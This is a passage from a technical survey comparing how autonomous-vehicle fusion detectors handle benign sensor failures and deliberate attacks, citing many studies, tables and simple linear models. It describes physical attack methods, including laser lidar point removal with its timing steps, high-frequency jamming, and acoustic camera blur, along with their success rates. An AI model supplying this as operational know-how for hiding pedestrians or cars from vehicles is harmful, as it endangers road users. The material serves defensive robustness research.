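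They proved that, with high probability, the average error is then barely larger than it would be with the worst choice of k sensors missing. Engineers would like this guarantee for fusion detectors, which would make robustness to attack about equal to tolerance of benign sensor failure. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the one with those k sensors missing, since the attacker can always make the corrupted sensors output only zeros.

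The guarantee therefore holds only for systems that have enough spare sensors to meet the 2k condition, follow a known linear rule with known noise statistics, and face an attacker who keeps to the same sensors. One camera and one lidar don't meet the 2k condition for k = 1, and a neural network that detects objects doesn't solve a linear estimation problem.

### Camera and lidar don't report the same fact

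A two-symbol code is only a rough model of a camera and a lidar, because the two sensors measure different things. How much redundancy they provide depends on what the detector has to decide.

| Question | Sensors that distinguish the answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a car here? | Camera and lidar | 2 |
| Is the car 25 m or 32 m away? | Mainly lidar | About 1 |
| Is it a bus or a truck? | Mainly camera | About 1 |

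A code with a minimum distance of 1 can't correct an erasure or detect an error. The frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues exploits this lack of redundancy. The camera image fits both the real car and the false points behind it, so there is no conflict between the camera and lidar data to detect.

The model also overstates how well detectors tolerate missing sensors. In a code, the surviving symbol carries the whole message, but even the best fusion detectors lose about a third of their mAP without lidar. A trained network may also do much worse than the ideal receiver the theory describes. Ordinarily trained detectors, for example, score near zero without lidar.

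Counting the sensors on the roof can exaggerate the redundancy further. The nuScenes vehicle's six cameras face different directions, so usually only one or two of them capture a given car. With the lidar, that makes two or three relevant sensors out of seven.

In a repetition code, any mismatch between copies proves there is an error. But intact cameras and lidars often disagree, such as at night or when a dark surface reflects little laser light. A detector that treated every disagreement as an attack would raise constant false alarms. A practical detector has to tolerate some disagreement, so it may not reliably detect even one false reading.

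But the model can also overstate the threat from attacks. It lets the attacker replace a symbol with any other, whereas a small patch may be unable to push the camera evidence below −1. The detector would then still find a car with lidar evidence of +3, even though a two-symbol code can't correct a single error. Guruswami and colleagues also assume that the receiver has no other information about the message, but a vehicle can use earlier frames in which the car was visible.

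### Uneven reliance on shared information

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, start from a model in which the sensors share only part of their information. The quantity to predict is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Here z₁ is information that only the camera provides, such as colour, and z₂ is information that only the lidar provides, such as depth. Both sensors provide z₃, which might indicate that an object is present. The fusion model therefore receives z₃ twice, and applies weight g₁ to the camera's copy and g₂ to the lidar's. Any weights with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ predict y perfectly on clean data.

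Suppose β₁ and β₂ are 1, β₃ is 10, and training happens to give g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 9. If every camera value is too high by 1, the prediction shifts by 1 + 1 = 2. The same error in the lidar values shifts it by 1 + 9 = 10. With an even split, either error would shift the prediction by 6. These splits are equally accurate on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test can't show how heavily the model relies on one sensor.

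The model also shows why it helps to know that a reading is missing. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ all equal 1, so that y = 12, and let g₁ and g₂ both be 5. If the camera is missing, the system can switch to weights that take all the shared information from the lidar, and predict 11. If the camera instead gives −1 for z₃, it still appears to be working, so the system has no signal to switch weights and the prediction drops to 1 − 5 + 1 + 5 = 2.

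To balance the two sensors, Kim and Ghosh proposed a training loss that they call maximum single source noise. It adds noise to one sensor at a time, calculates the loss for each case, and keeps the larger value:

loss = max(loss with a noisy camera, loss with a noisy lidar)

In the linear model, with independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared errors from camera noise and lidar noise are σ²(β₁² + g₁²) and σ²(β₂² + g₂²). Standard robust training adds noise to both sensors at once, which leads to an even split of β₃. But an even split isn't always best. If β₁ = 1, β₂ = 7, β₃ = 10 and σ² = 1, it gives errors of 26 for the camera and 74 for the lidar. The new loss shifts shared weight to the camera, with g₁ = 7.4 and g₂ = 2.6, which makes both errors about 56.

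Kim and Ghosh then trained AVOD, the detector that Park and colleagues later attacked, to find cars in KITTI. They added strong Gaussian noise either to the pixel values or to the coordinates of the lidar points. The table shows average precision on cars of moderate difficulty for a version of AVOD that fuses features by averaging them.

| Training | Clean data | Noise in one sensor, worse case | Gap between the two sensors |
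|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| Noise in one sensor, alternating | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 |
| Noise in one sensor, larger loss | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |

Training on the larger loss raised the worse of the two scores by 20 points and almost removed the gap between the sensors. Accuracy on clean data fell by less than half a point for easy and hard cars, which fits Kim and Ghosh's description of it as preserved, but it fell by 5.6 points for cars of moderate difficulty.

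Kim and Ghosh also replaced the averaging with a layer that learns which camera and lidar features to mix. Even without noise in training, this raised the worse score from 41.8 to 54.0, but it lowered accuracy on clean data from 72.7 to 67.7.

These results lie between tolerance of benign failure and robustness to attack, because the loss is based on the worse of the two sensors but the false values within that sensor are random. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that Kim and Ghosh mainly considered Gaussian noise.

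In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh analyse a version of their loss for a linear classifier in which an attacker can shift each input value by at most ε. If each kind of information is a single number, an attack on the camera lowers the score for the correct class by ε(|β₁| + |g₁|). The weights β₁ and g₁ therefore determine how much contrary evidence the attacker can produce, which is m in the car example.

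They conclude that if neither sensor's own information dominates, training against attacks on both sensors at once protects equally well against attacks on one. This needs a qualification. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 10, an attack on both sensors lowers the score by 12ε whether β₃ is split between them 5 and 5 or 10 and 0, so training against that attack does not favor the even split. But the worst attack on a single sensor lowers the score by 6ε with the even split and 11ε with the uneven one.

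Kim and Ghosh didn't test the adversarial version of their loss on AVOD and left attacks on deep fusion models to future work. The later camera attack by Park and colleagues still hid most vehicles from a version of AVOD that used Kim and Ghosh's design.

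## Random disturbance and chosen disturbance

False readings differ from one another as well as from missing ones. An attacker looks for the most harmful direction in which to change an image. Random noise almost never changes the image in that direction, because an image contains so many numbers.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also defines corruption robustness as an average and adversarial robustness as a minimum, but for image classifiers, which give each picture one label. The average weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world.

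### How far away the nearest error is

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use a linear classifier to explain the difference between random and chosen disturbance. The classifier adds up weighted pixel values and decides by the sign of the sum, so a flat surface separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Let D be the distance from a clean image to that surface.

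Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface affects the decision. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds D:

μ = Φ(−D/σ), and therefore D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

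With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. In n dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a 32 × 32 colour image (3,072 numbers). Random noise of that length causes an error 1% of the time, but an attacker needs a change only one twenty-fourth as long. In three dimensions, the typical length of the noise would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

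The gap widens with image size. A full nuScenes camera image has 4.32 million colour values, so the same noise would have a length of about 208. For a linear classifier with the same 1% error rate, the nearest error would still be 0.23 from the clean image, nearly 900 times closer than a typical noisy image.

Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error surprisingly little. The formula gives these distances for σ = 0.1:

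| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

The nearest error would be as far away as the noisy images themselves, at a distance of 5.54, only if the error rate were about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. No test with random noise could confirm a rate that low.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance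 of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were about 31 away from the original. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case. Errors in noise therefore set an upper limit on robustness to attack, at least for the noisy images. A low error rate doesn't provide the lower limit that an engineer would need to guarantee a minimum accuracy under attack, because a small pocket of errors right beside the clean image would hardly change μ, yet an attacker could use it.

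### Attackers with limited freedom

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out what happens between pure noise and a free choice of direction. (This is Alhussein Fawzi, not the Fawzi who studied attacked sensors in control systems.) Let d be the number of dimensions of the image and r the distance to the nearest error. Along a single random direction, a change has to be roughly √d × r long to cause an error. If the attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions, the required length falls to about

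√(d/m) × r

An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as one who controls them all. For a typical ImageNet classifier, random noise must be about 400 times as long (√d), so an attacker who controls even a small share of the dimensions removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise.

The result holds only if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the image, and the boundary must be flatter as m shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. On average, the measured distances were within 10% of the prediction, even when the search covered only 1% of the dimensions. They also changed an image's label by adding only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various sizes and positions and too faint to see.

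A patch that covers 1% of an image also confines the attacker to 1% of its dimensions. But the factor of ten is only a rough guide for patches, because their pixels aren't a random subspace. Pixels on a car's rear usually matter more for detecting that car than pixels in the sky. A printed pattern can also change its pixels by far more than an invisible attack can, which partly makes up for the attacker controlling fewer of them.

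The formula may help explain why corruption tolerance among Zhu and colleagues' camera-only detectors predicted their robustness to fixed patches better than their robustness to changes in every pixel. An attack is more like a random disturbance when the attacker has less freedom, as with a fixed patch.

### Linked or independent?

Ford and colleagues concluded that robustness to noise and robustness to attack are closely linked. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, and adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. Several published defences that only made gradient searches fail, without moving errors further from the inputs, didn't improve accuracy in noise. A noise test is therefore an easy way to expose some false claims of robustness.

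Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained classifiers on five groups of animals from ImageNet. They trained one model on ten common disturbances, including noise, blur, rotation and partial obstruction, and others on attacks. They then divided accuracy under each disturbance by accuracy on clean images.

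| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on ten disturbances | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all ten disturbances | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| White-box PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Training on common disturbances gave almost no protection against the attack, and training on attacks left average robustness to common disturbances unchanged. Laugros and colleagues took this as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the average stayed the same only because large gains and losses cancelled out. Training on attacks greatly improved robustness to noise and blur, as Ford and colleagues would expect, and reduced robustness to changes in contrast and brightness.

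Ford and colleagues also found that training against one kind of disturbance can reduce accuracy under another. Their adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate under the most severe contrast corruption, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. Training on Gaussian noise raised another model's accuracy under that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

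*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation. Noise consists largely of fine variation from pixel to pixel, whereas fog and contrast loss change the image gradually over large areas. Both kinds of training make a network less sensitive to fine variation and more sensitive to gradual change. Later results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of disturbance. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (2023), Siedel, Shao and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of random noises. Its average error fell by 12 percentage points over 19 corruptions, but by only 4.4 points over the 15 that weren't noise.

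The two teams still disagree about whether training on random disturbances helps against attacks, perhaps because they measured different things. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, which can detect a small improvement. Laugros and colleagues measured accuracy over a fixed range of attack strengths, up to 5% of the pixel range, which can miss it. If one model's nearest error is at 0.2 and another's is at 0.4, an attack of size 1 defeats both, and both score zero. Noise was also only one of the ten training disturbances Laugros and colleagues used, which could have diluted its effect.

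### Why the link doesn't cover a removed sensor

Switching off a camera tests something different from adding noise, however strong. Adding random noise to many copies of an image moves them away from the original in all directions, and the share that cause errors shows roughly how close the original is to the detector's decision boundary. Switching off the camera replaces the image with a blank one, which is a single point far from the original. For each scene, the test shows only whether the detector still finds the car with that blank image.

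A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a camera image consists of two values, both equal to 1, and a linear detector detects a car when its total score is above 0. The lidar contributes 3 to the score. Detector A weights the two camera values by 1 and 1, and detector B weights them by 6 and −4, so the camera contributes 2 in both.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both sensors | 5 | 5 |
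| Score with the camera values at zero | 3 | 3 |
| Car missed under camera noise with σ = 1 | 0.02% | 24% |
| Shortest camera change that hides the car | 3.54 | 0.69 |

The removal test doesn't distinguish the detectors because the effect of removal depends only on what the weights add up to for this image. The noise test identifies B as the fragile detector because the effects of noise and attack both depend on the length of the weight vector, which is √2 for A and √52 for B.

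The closest thing to a missing input in the experiments by Laugros and colleagues is obstruction, a square mask over 5% to 15% of the image. Adversarial training barely changed robustness to obstruction. The ordinary model scored 0.95, and the models trained on four different attacks scored between 0.93 and 0.95. However, the ordinary model lost so little accuracy under obstruction that there was little room for improvement.

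Work on other kinds of multimodal model also suggests that removing an input tests a separate kind of robustness. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026), models trained on text and images almost always did worse when the images were missing than models trained on text alone. The paper links this to dependencies that form between the inputs during training. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports that partly corrupted data from a radio-tag sensor can harm a fusion model more than losing the sensor entirely, even though the corruption was not chosen to cause errors.

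### Larger comparisons since 2025

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is the largest test of this relation for object detection, covering 61 detectors that use only camera images. It compares each detector's worst mAP over a set of image corruptions with its worst mAP under two standard white-box attacks. It found no correlation between the two, but a strong one between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under corruption.

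This is weaker evidence of independence than the number of detectors suggests. Nearly all of them failed under fog and some kinds of motion blur, so the worst-case corruption scores were too low and too similar to support firm conclusions. The same benchmark tested 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel. Almost all of these models failed under attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Their scores varied more under attacks that limit the total length of the change, and robustness to these attacks had a modest positive correlation with robustness to corruption.

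*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found a similar pattern in a controlled experiment. As the researchers narrowed one layer of an image classifier, its accuracy under common corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with its clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was low at every width. A good corruption score may therefore mostly reflect a good clean score. But because the attacks defeated every model, the results can't show whether a weaker attack would have ranked them in the same order.

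### Adversarial training on one sensor

If robustness were a general property, training a fusion detector against camera attacks might also help it withstand lidar attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They built four versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws 2D boxes on images, and turned the lidar points into a depth map aligned with the camera image. Their "early fusion" version receives colour and depth as one input. Their "late fusion" version extracts features from each sensor separately and concatenates them, which Wei and colleagues would call feature-level fusion. The other two versions use one sensor each.

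On 202 undisturbed frames from the Waymo dataset, the early-fusion detector scored 36.1 mAP, late fusion 35.0, camera-only 32.2 and lidar-only 23.8. The attacks shifted pixel values or moved lidar points, across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars. Both fusion detectors generally withstood attacks on one sensor better than the detector that used only that sensor. This supports a modest form of the redundancy argument, that a second sensor helps but does not guarantee any minimum accuracy.

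Before adversarial training, early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion when the attacker could change the whole image. Under the other attacks, the difference was almost negligible. After adversarial training, early fusion's advantage against whole-image attacks largely disappeared too.

Training a fusion detector against attacks on one sensor often made it less robust, even to attacks on that sensor. When Wang and colleagues trained early fusion on attacks across the whole image, its clean mAP fell from 36.1 to 20.0. It also became less robust to image attacks, except at strengths where every version did very badly. Late fusion gained robustness, but only to attacks on the whole image. The same kind of training helped the camera-only detector at moderate attack strengths, so fusion seems to be the cause of the problem.

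Training against attacks on one sensor also usually made the detectors more vulnerable to attacks on the other, which Wang and colleagues call a cross-channel externality. Training on attacks across the whole image made both fusion versions much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks usually made them more vulnerable to image attacks, but to a lesser degree. The exception was late fusion trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which lost almost no robustness to image attacks.

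Kim and Ghosh's linear model provides a possible explanation. If training makes the camera appear unreliable, the network can rely more on the lidar for information that both sensors carry, so false lidar values do more harm. Wang and colleagues didn't measure such a shift. Some of the apparent externality is also a general loss of accuracy, because a detector that scores 20.0 on clean data has already lost 16 points before any change to the lidar data.

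Training on attacks against both sensors at once worked slightly better. Early fusion trained this way beat the same detector without adversarial training when attacks covered the whole image or the whole point cloud. Late fusion was worse than its own untrained baseline under image attacks, and every trained fusion detector was worse than its baseline when lidar attacks were confined to car boxes. Training on attacks confined to car boxes almost always gave better results than training on whole-input attacks, even when the test attack covered the whole input. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a detector that has learned to treat every pixel as false draws boxes that are far too large.

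These experiments used 2D boxes and a small test set, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to 3D detectors. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists cross-channel externalities as something that adversarial training for fusion must account for. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that equally strong attacks do different amounts of damage depending on which input they target, and proposes training that reduces and balances the model's sensitivity to each input.

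### Training on corruptions and attacks together

In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) report large gains against both corruptions and attacks from adding a single module. The module predicts the current bird's-eye-view map from the previous one and the vehicle's motion, then uses the prediction to pick out consistent information from the current, possibly damaged map. The table shows NDS for BEVFusion, with disturbances applied only to the cameras.

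| Camera input | Used in training | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Brightness | Yes | 52.2 | 70.2 |
| Fog | Yes | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| PGD attack | Yes | 51.1 | 70.7 |
| Failed cameras | No | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | No | 45.2 | 70.8 |

The results don't show that tolerance of benign failures makes a detector robust to attack, because the training set contained two attacks as well as fog, brightness changes and lost frames. The Carlini–Wagner attack was new to the module, but like the two training attacks it uses the model's gradients to find harmful changes, so training on those two could account for the entire gain against it. To test whether tolerance carries over to attacks, Zhuo and colleagues would have to train on the three natural corruptions alone and then run all three attacks.

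The attack scores also need some caution because Zhuo and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the attacks against the detector with the module attached, as an informed attacker would. Some of their results suggest they didn't. On LSS, a camera-only model, quadrupling the allowed change in a single-step attack halved the unprotected model's score, from 13.9 to 6.9, but lowered the protected model's score only from 28.6 to 28.2. A recomputed attack would normally do more damage when allowed four times the change.

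The unprotected baseline is also unusually weak. Brightness changes alone lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 26% here, whereas BEVFusion-MIT kept an average of 97% of its NDS under MultiCorrupt's camera corruptions. The severity settings differ, but the weak baseline makes RESBev's gains look larger than they would have on MultiCorrupt.

Park and colleagues tested more cleanly whether tolerance of ordinary corruption carries over to attacks on a fusion detector. They retrained AVOD on ordinary image corruptions alone, which barely lowered the attack's success rate.

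## Attacks that resemble sensor failures

Some attacks need no computed pattern and leave the detector with much the same data as an ordinary fault. An attacker can cover a camera, shake it until its images blur, or erase lidar points with a laser. Tolerance of benign failures should carry over to these attacks at least in part. The extent depends on how closely the damaged data match those of the fault, and on how much harm the attacker adds by choosing which object to target and when.

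Some benchmarks treat such attacks as a kind of corruption. *Unity is Strength* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones against simulated physical attacks, five on lidar and six on cameras, to study how fusion and its architecture affect robustness.

### A dark or blurred camera

A covered or disconnected camera gives the same black image whether the cause is an attack or a fault, so results from failure tests apply directly to the attack. When Yu and colleagues blacked out only the front camera, TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 65.3 and MVX-Net's from 61.0 to 47.8. These averages cover objects on all sides of the vehicle, most of them outside the front camera's view, so the loss among objects ahead is probably much larger. The loss within the blocked camera's view matters more for an attack, because an attacker would choose the camera that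 faces the target area, such as a crossing.

Yu and colleagues found that mud usually lowered mAP more than the loss of one camera did, and they suspected that a black image harms detection less than a muddy one. If so, a missing-camera test would understate the harm from a partly blocked lens. But their mud test affected more than one camera. When they blacked out all the cameras except the front one, every detector scored lower than it did with mud.

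Blur is a less obvious case because the camera still produces an image. In an attack called Poltergeist, loud sound disturbs a camera's stabiliser and smears its images. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated four kinds of motion blur based on this attack, three kinds of ordinary blur, and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. They tested five camera-radar models, two that detect objects (RADIANT and CRN) and three that estimate depth. They altered only the front camera's images. The table shows mAP on nuScenes at three increasing strengths.

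| Change to the front image | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 47.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 33.6, 27.7, 27.2 | 44.2, 36.2, 35.3 |
| Vertical motion blur | 29.0, 27.2, 27.2 | 40.7, 36.1, 35.4 |
| Extra lens | 31.1, 27.6, 27.0 | 43.4, 39.0, 36.6 |

The scores level off under strong blur. Median, horizontal and radial blur also bring CRN down to about 35 and RADIANT to about 27. These different distortions probably lead to the same scores because they remove nearly all the useful information from the front image, so the remaining score comes from the other five cameras.

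Results from a missing-camera test support this explanation. Both camera–radar detectors lost about 25% of their mAP under the strongest Gaussian blur. In Yu and colleagues' test, the camera-only DETR3D lost 26% when its front camera went dark. Strong blur therefore seems to act much like a missing camera, and radar makes up for almost none of the loss. A missing-camera test would probably estimate the damage from such attacks well. However, the models and test conditions differ, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure either detector with the front camera off.

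The depth models did worse. In one of them, Cam&mmWave, the average depth error rose about fivefold under the strongest Gaussian blur.

Changes to the radar data had much less effect. The radar tests start from different clean scores (57.5 mAP for CRN and 38.0 for RADIANT), so only the drops in mAP can be compared with the camera tests. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP by 1.6 points and RADIANT's by 1.0. Adding false radar points equal to half the original number lowered CRN's mAP by 3.8 points, more than the removal did, and RADIANT's by 0.8.

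Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to the models' dependence on dense camera features. The detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match. This explanation is plausible, but the tests don't rule out an attacker hiding an object through the radar. Although Zhou and colleagues call the disturbances adversarial, they didn't optimise any of them against a model or aim them at a particular object, so the results are closer to a corruption benchmark than to a measurement of robustness to attack.

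### How a laser removes lidar points

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo by default. The sensor or the driving software also discards points that are very close to the sensor, where readings are unreliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used these two features to erase real objects:

1. A light detector at the roadside picks up the lidar's pulses, which reveal the timing of its scan.
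2. The attacker's laser fires strong pulses back, timed to look like echoes from a surface just in front of the lidar.
3. The lidar records these false echoes and ignores the weaker real ones.
4. The filter discards the false points because they are too close, which leaves a gap in the point cloud.

The Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar in these experiments, discards points within 40 cm, and Apollo's default settings raise the limit to 90 cm.

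Nothing marks the gap as a missing reading, and a lidar also gets no echo from open sky, so a detector may treat the gap as evidence of empty space. In the earlier example that adds camera and lidar evidence, the lidar value could fall below 0 instead of staying at 0. A wet black car causes the same problem without an attacker, so lidar object failure is the closest benign test.

If the vehicle can recognise the gap, it can treat the reading as missing. Cao and colleagues proposed two checks for this attack. One detected 91.2% of attacks, with false alarms in 17.5% of normal cases, and the other detected all of them, with false alarms in 0.02%.

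### Fusion detectors without the target's lidar points

To test fusion detectors, Cao and colleagues digitally removed lidar points from KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 m away, and left the camera images unchanged. They chose targets that a lidar detector had found with high confidence, and widened the erased sector one degree at a time. The table shows how often each system still detected the target.

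| Target | Erased sector | Frustum ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | None | 73% | 80% | 63% |
| Pedestrian | 2° | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| Pedestrian | 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pedestrian | 8° (all points) | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Vehicle | None | 72% | 82% | 44% |
| Vehicle | 6° | 37% | 43% | 15% |
| Vehicle | 15° | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Vehicle | 24° (all points) | 6% | 8% | 0% |

The camera barely helped any of them, though for different reasons. Autoware accepts an object only if the camera and lidar detections overlap by at least half, so it rejects any object that the lidar misses. Frustum ConvNet finds candidates in the image but needs lidar points to place the box. AVOD combines feature maps from both sensors. Park and colleagues had hidden most vehicles from AVOD by changing only the image, so an attacker can make it miss vehicles by attacking either sensor.

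The result for Frustum ConvNet looks somewhat worse than it is because a vehicle counted as detected only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of their combined volume. Averaged over thresholds from 10% to 90%, Frustum ConvNet detected 78% of vehicles before they lost their lidar points and 29% after they had lost them all, so it could still roughly locate some vehicles from the image. After the same loss, AVOD detected 12% and Autoware detected none.

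The physical tests used lidar alone. With the laser 8 m from a stationary lidar, the attack erased every point on a pedestrian walking 4 m in front of the sensor. It worked at distances of up to 10 m. Against a car moving at 5 km/h, its success rate was 83.6% for removing all of the target's points and 92.7% for removing at least 90% of them.

### Newer lidars leave a different kind of damage

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on three older and six newer lidars. The newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Both features prevent an attacker from predicting the scan, so the synchronised attack no longer works. One newer lidar, the Hesai XT32, also doesn't discard points for being too close.

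Sato and colleagues found an attack, high-frequency removal, that needs no synchronisation. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so at least one arrives during each measurement. Because the pulses arrive at random times, the points on a car scatter to random distances or disappear. The attack removed more than 5,000 points within a 10 by 10 m area, enough to cover five cars.

Newer sensors differ greatly in how they react to unsynchronised pulses. When the team tuned a similar attack to create as many false points as possible, it produced 19,182 on the Livox Horizon, 113 on the XT32 and 28 on the Ouster OS1-32. A result from one sensor may therefore not hold for another. The test counted injected points, so it didn't measure how easily each lidar loses real ones.

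Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, developed an adaptive version of high-frequency removal that fires only while the lidar is scanning the target and works on recent lidars with pulse fingerprints. Their driving test of removal used an older lidar, the VLP-32c, on a vehicle running Autoware at 5 km/h, at night on a private road. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a countermeasure, a chip meant to accept only echoes of the lidar's own laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can also make a lidar malfunction.

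High-frequency removal resembles a sensor failure less closely than the older attack does. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, with false points statistically indistinguishable from real ones. A test that deletes an object's points reproduces the loss of the object but not the scattered false points, so tolerance of missing points is a weaker predictor of resistance to this attack. The noise may also make the attack easier to notice. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), sudden changes in point density usually reveal jamming, whereas carefully timed spoofing is stealthier but hard to sustain against a moving vehicle.

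### Choosing the target

How well a failure test predicts resistance to targeted point removal depends on which points the test deletes. One passage by Yu and colleagues on lidar object failure could mean that each point in an object's box vanishes with a probability of 0.5, but another states that all of the object's points vanish together with that probability.

Their results fit the second description. The lidar-only detector CenterPoint scored 56.8 mAP on clean data and exactly half that, 28.4, under object failure. If points vanished independently, a car with 20 points would lose them all only about once in a million draws. CMT's results in MultiCorrupt also show that random thinning does much less harm.

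TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6 in the same test, almost as steep a drop as CenterPoint's, even though TransFusion also had intact camera images. If half of the objects lose their lidar points and mAP roughly halves, the detector is probably missing nearly all of the objects without points. An attacker who can erase the points on one chosen pedestrian would then succeed perhaps close to 100% of the time, even though mAP falls only by about half.

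In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested targeted removal on other detectors. They simulated the adaptive high-frequency attack on the Waymo dataset, using removal rates that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues measured on real hardware. Each attack follows one vehicle and deletes points in a sector around it. The table compares LoGoNet, which uses cameras and lidar, with DSVT, which uses lidar alone.

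| Sector width | Points removed in sector | Target missed by LoGoNet | Target missed by DSVT | LoGoNet's overall mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 68.6 |
| 10° | 97% | 84% | 84% | 66.9 |
| 20° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64.9 |
| 30° | 99% | 93% | 92% | 62.6 |
| 40° | 98% | 93% | 93% | 62.6 |
| 50° | 90% | 68% | 71% | 63.9 |
| 60° | 90% | 68% | 71% | 63.6 |

With a 20° sector, LoGoNet missed the target every time but kept 95% of its mAP. The mAP stayed high because about half of the frames contain no attack and because the score averages over all the other vehicles in the scene.

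The camera made almost no difference to whether the target was detected. The few remaining lidar points mattered more. When a tenth of the points remained, LoGoNet detected about a third of the targets.

The miss rates cover only frames in which the simulated attack fired, and they include vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway. ATLAS also treats a vehicle as detected only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70%, so LoGoNet may have placed boxes near some of the vehicles counted as missed. Yu and colleagues lowered this threshold to 30% for the camera-only DETR3D on the same dataset, because boxes estimated from images rarely meet strict limits. The simulation also deletes points without adding the scattered noise that a real high-frequency attack leaves.

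Masked-modal training should help considerably against removal attacks that leave a clean gap. In the object-failure test by Zhang, Wang and Zuo, CMT, which is trained this way, kept most of its clean accuracy. The detectors without such training did far worse, which suggests that whole objects vanished in this test too, so CMT must find most of the objects that have lost their points. It would probably withstand a clean removal attack, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

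### Choosing the moment

An attacker can also choose when an object disappears and for how long. ATLAS uses attacks of 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 44 m. Random failures that occur independently in each frame almost never last that long.

The attack doesn't have to last until the collision. Once the object reappears at distance d, a car with speed v and deceleration a can stop in time only if

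v² / (2a) < d

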